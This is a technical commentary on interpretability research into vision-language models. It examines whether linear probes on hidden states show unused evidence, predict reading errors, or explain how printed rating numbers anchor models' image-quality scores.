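When Zhang deleted the directions that the probe used in Qwen3-VL-8B, or made them up to four times as strong, accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 points. The model's output apparently doesn't depend on those directions, so the probe's success doesn't show that the model had computed the answer but didn't output it. The gap between the probe and the model's answers was also not general. When the task was to match points between real photographs, the probe beat the corrected answers by at most 2.6 points.

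The size of the gap also depends on where the probe is placed. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested LLaVA-NeXT 7B on dog breeds. A probe on the vision encoder's output scored 90.4% and one on the projector's output 87.2%, while the model's answers were right 31.0% of the time. A probe on the language model's output scored 37.5%, so most of the drop in accuracy came before the model put its answer into words. This last probe averaged over tokens, which may have hidden some of the signal.

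*CueClash* (2026) found a similar mismatch for the layout of objects in a scene. A linear regression on the hidden states recovered the layout much more accurately than the model's own drawn map did. The paper treats this as evidence that the information is available, whether or not the model uses it.

### How many errors occur although the evidence is there?

Veikherman and colleagues tried to estimate how often a model answers incorrectly even though its internal representations contain the necessary evidence. They used questions about an object's color, material or shape. They applied the logit lens to the image tokens over the object and checked how highly each layer ranked the correct word, such as "red", against its alternatives. A classifier combined these rankings across layers, and a separate probe tested whether the model had located the object. They detected the necessary evidence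 for 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's wrong answers and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

A probe can also report evidence that isn't there, so they derived a lower bound. Let μ be the true share of errors with the evidence present, and let q be the share of the other errors in which the probe correctly reports nothing. Then

(1 − μ) × q ≤ share of all errors in which the probe reports nothing

For LLaVA, the right-hand side is 15.6%. Nobody can observe q directly, so Veikherman and colleagues estimated it by adding noise to the object and measuring how often the probe detected nothing. Their published bound implies a rate of about 69%. This gives 1 − μ ≤ 0.156 / 0.69, or about 22.5%, so the evidence was present in at least 77.5% of the errors. The corresponding bound for Qwen is 61.0%.

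The main weakness of this estimate is its assumption that q is at least as high as the rate on noisy images. A probe might rank "yellow" highly because it detects a banana, even if the model has not encoded the banana's color. Noise hides the banana too, so the rate on noisy images could be higher than q. If q were only 40%, the lower bound would fall to 61% for LLaVA and 25% for Qwen. The conclusion that the model had encoded the evidence in most of its errors is therefore much safer for LLaVA than for Qwen.

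The probe also receives the object's location from human annotations, so some of these "unused evidence" errors may be failures to find the right object. When Veikherman and colleagues increased the attention from the text to the object's location, they corrected 25.2% of the errors with detected evidence and 12% of the others. This supports their distinction between the two kinds of error, but about three-quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained.

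None of these questions involved printed text. The same method could test whether the image tokens over a digit rank the correct number highly when the model names the wrong one.

### Can hidden states predict reading errors?

A probe can be useful without recovering the text. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether an answer about text was correct, so that a system could withhold doubtful answers. They used small four-layer networks instead of linear probes. Each network's input was the hidden state at one layer, averaged over the tokens of the finished answer. They combined the predictions from the five best layers by voting.

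Their main measure, abstention accuracy, is the share of cases in which the system gives a correct answer or withholds a wrong one. The table shows averages over four benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 64.6% | 71.4% |
| Model fine-tuned to judge answers | 72.2% | 66.7% |
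| Hidden-state probes | 75.0% | 72.7% |

For Qwen, always answering or always declining, whichever works better on each benchmark, would score roughly 58%. The probes clearly do better, but they beat the best alternative for each model by only 2.8 points for Qwen and 1.3 for Gemma, less than a reader might expect from the 7.6% improvement in the paper's abstract.

On three of the four benchmarks, the most useful layers were 15 to 20 of 28 in Qwen and roughly 20 to 30 of 48 in Gemma. The probes transferred poorly to other benchmarks. Those that Yao and colleagues trained for Qwen on SEED-Bench-2-Plus, a set of questions about charts, maps and web pages, averaged 53.7% on the other three benchmarks, while agreement among sampled answers, which needs no training, scored 68.0%. Probes trained on the broader OCRBench v2 did better, scoring 66.8% against 63.1% for agreement.

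Yao and colleagues also covered text with white boxes, added noise, asked about text that wasn't there, and inserted phrases such as "I'm not sure" before the answer. The probes averaged 82.5%, which they take as a sign that the probes detect uncertainty in general. I would want to know how often declining was the right choice, because when the text is hidden, almost every answer is wrong and a probe that always declines would score very well.

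A probe could predict errors by detecting blur, tiny print or a hard question, even if the model's activations don't encode the right answer. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026), by contrast, probes on the last prompt token identified the items in the correct solution more accurately than they predicted whether the model would answer correctly. The paper does not conclude from this that the model had already solved the task internally.

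### The same separability, very different ratings

In Shalankin's study, the probes do equally well in models that behave quite differently. Each model rated all 4,200 images, and Shalankin measured how much of the variation in its scores the printed number explains:

η² = variance of the average scores for the six numbers / total variance of the scores

The result is 0.18 for Gemma 4 E4B and 0.77 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Shalankin did not probe Qwen3-VL-8B, but the five probed models still range from 0.18 to 0.63. Their maximum probe accuracies differ by only 0.05 percentage points, so accuracy can't explain the range. Early separability doesn't imply a strong effect either, since Gemma 4 E4B reaches 99.0% probe accuracy at layer 6 but has the weakest effect.

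A simple linear model shows why this is possible. Suppose a photograph contributes s to the hidden state and a printed number a contributes a·v, where v is a fixed direction. If the model computes its score with weights u, then

score = u·(s + a·v) = u·s + a(u·v)

A probe can separate the numbers as long as v is large enough compared with the variation between photographs. The number's effect on the score depends on u·v, so if u and v are at right angles, the number has no effect, however accurate the probe is.

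In this model, each value of η² corresponds to a shift in the score. The table gives this shift in units of the standard deviation of scores across different photographs with the same printed number.

| η² | Shift when the printed number changes from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|
| 0.18 | 1.4 standard deviations |
| 0.63 | 3.8 standard deviations |
| 0.77 | 5.4 standard deviations |

Even the weakest effect is therefore not small. But η² also depends on how much a model's scores vary between photographs, so a model with a higher η² can have a smaller average shift. One model has an η² of 0.63 and an average shift of 1.36 points, while another has an η² of 0.44 and a shift of 1.60 points. Gemma 4 E4B has both the lowest η² and the smallest average shift, at 0.63 points, and Qwen3-VL-8B has the highest η² and the largest shift, at 2.42 points.

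A model may read the printed number and still shift its rating only slightly, since the prompt asks about the photograph's visual appeal and the right response is to ignore the print. The number's influence also seems to depend on the words around it. "Score: 2/10" lowered Gemma 4 E4B's ratings by 0.57 points and "Another person rated this 2/10" lowered them by 0.28, while a bare "2/10" had no significant effect. Shalankin did not run the probes on these other wordings.

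### Is the printed number stronger than blur?

Shalankin writes in the abstract that the printed numbers used as anchors have 2.5 times the effect of severe image degradation. The figure comes from Qwen3-VL-4B, whose ratings moved by 2.09 points on average with a printed number and by 0.85 points with blurred or compressed images.

The 0.85 is an average over three levels of blur and three of JPEG compression, some of them mild. Moderate compression raised the ratings by 0.58 to 0.69 points. The strongest blur, which left the photographs nearly unrecognizable, lowered them by 2.15 points, an effect about as large as that of a printed number.

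The comparison was meant to show that the print does more than damage the picture, but the ratings for different numbers already show this more directly. An image with a 2 and an image with an 8 have the same kind of white box and nearly the same amount of ink, so damage to the picture can't explain why the 8 gets a higher rating.

### Where can a probe predict the rating?

Shalankin also trained linear regressions to predict each model's own ratings of photographs without printed text from its hidden states. There were no human ratings, so these probes don't measure how well a layer predicts the quality of a photograph. R² is the share of the variance in the ratings that the probe explains.

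| Model | First layer with R² above 0.5 | Best layer for the rating | Best R² | Saturation layer for the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | L1 | L29 | 0.91 | L12 |
| Gemma 3 4B | L1 | L34 | 0.85 | L34 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | L4 | L21 | 0.85 | L14 |
| MiniCPM-V-4 | L4 | L16 | 0.81 | L12 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | L12 | L20 | 0.69 | L12 |

In four of the five models, the rating is easiest to predict at a layer deeper than the saturation layer. In Gemma 3 4B, both layers are L34, so Shalankin's claim that the saturation layer is suboptimal for predicting the rating in all five models is wrong.

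Shalankin interprets the delay as evidence that reading the number and representing visual quality are distinct capabilities. A difference in difficulty could produce the same pattern. Six printed numbers are easy to tell apart, so accuracy soon reaches its maximum, while predicting a rating leaves room for improvement at every layer. The model also has to compute the rating, so it should be easier to predict in later layers.

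Qwen3.5-4B looks like the slowest model, and Shalankin suggests that its linear attention delays the representation of quality. But it was the only model he ran at a temperature of 0.7 instead of 0, which adds randomness to its ratings that no probe can predict. If a quarter of the variance were random, the highest possible R² would be 0.75, and a probe would have to explain two-thirds of the predictable variance, instead of half, to pass 0.5.

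A more useful experiment would apply the rating probes to the photographs with printed numbers. If the predicted rating rises with the number from a certain layer onward, the number moves the hidden state in a direction associated with higher ratings. In the linear model above, the slope of this rise would estimate u·v, which probe accuracy for the number does not measure. Comparing the slopes across models might explain why some models' ratings move so much more than others'.

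### What can cosine similarity show?

Shalankin considers text and image "fused" once the cosine similarity between hidden states with and without print exceeds 0.95. Gemma 3 4B passes this threshold at L1 and Gemma 4 E4B at L2, while the other three models never do.

High similarity only means that the printed text has hardly changed the vector's direction. The model may have combined the text with the picture, or the text may have had almost no effect yet. For instance, a comparison at the last token would give a similarity of exactly 1 at L0, before anything from the image has reached that token. The number can still be readable when similarity is high, since Gemma 3 4B's similarity peaks at L15, after the breakthrough layer.

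A large component that all hidden states share can also push the similarity up. Suppose every hidden state is the sum of the same vector of length 10 and a vector of length 1 that depends on the image. Even if the image-dependent parts of two photographs are at right angles to each other and to the shared vector, the cosine similarity is 100/101, or about 0.99. Under Shalankin's rule, two unrelated photographs would count as fused. Subtracting the average hidden state first would give a similarity of 0.

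Low similarity is more informative, since it shows that the print has substantially changed the hidden state. It doesn't show whether the number matters, because the clean photograph also lacks the white box and the rest of the sentence. Comparing the versions with a 2 and an 8 would isolate the effect of the number. The similarity between different photographs would provide a baseline.

Even a well-controlled similarity measurement wouldn't show whether the model uses what has changed. In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) trained five versions of a model to generate vectors resembling the relevant part of an image before answering. The versions whose vectors were most similar to their targets gave the least accurate answers, with a correlation of −0.94 between similarity and accuracy. That correlation depends heavily on two versions with nearly identical results, but the team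 also tested the vectors directly. Replacing them with zeros, adding noise, or swapping in vectors from another image changed accuracy by at most about four points.
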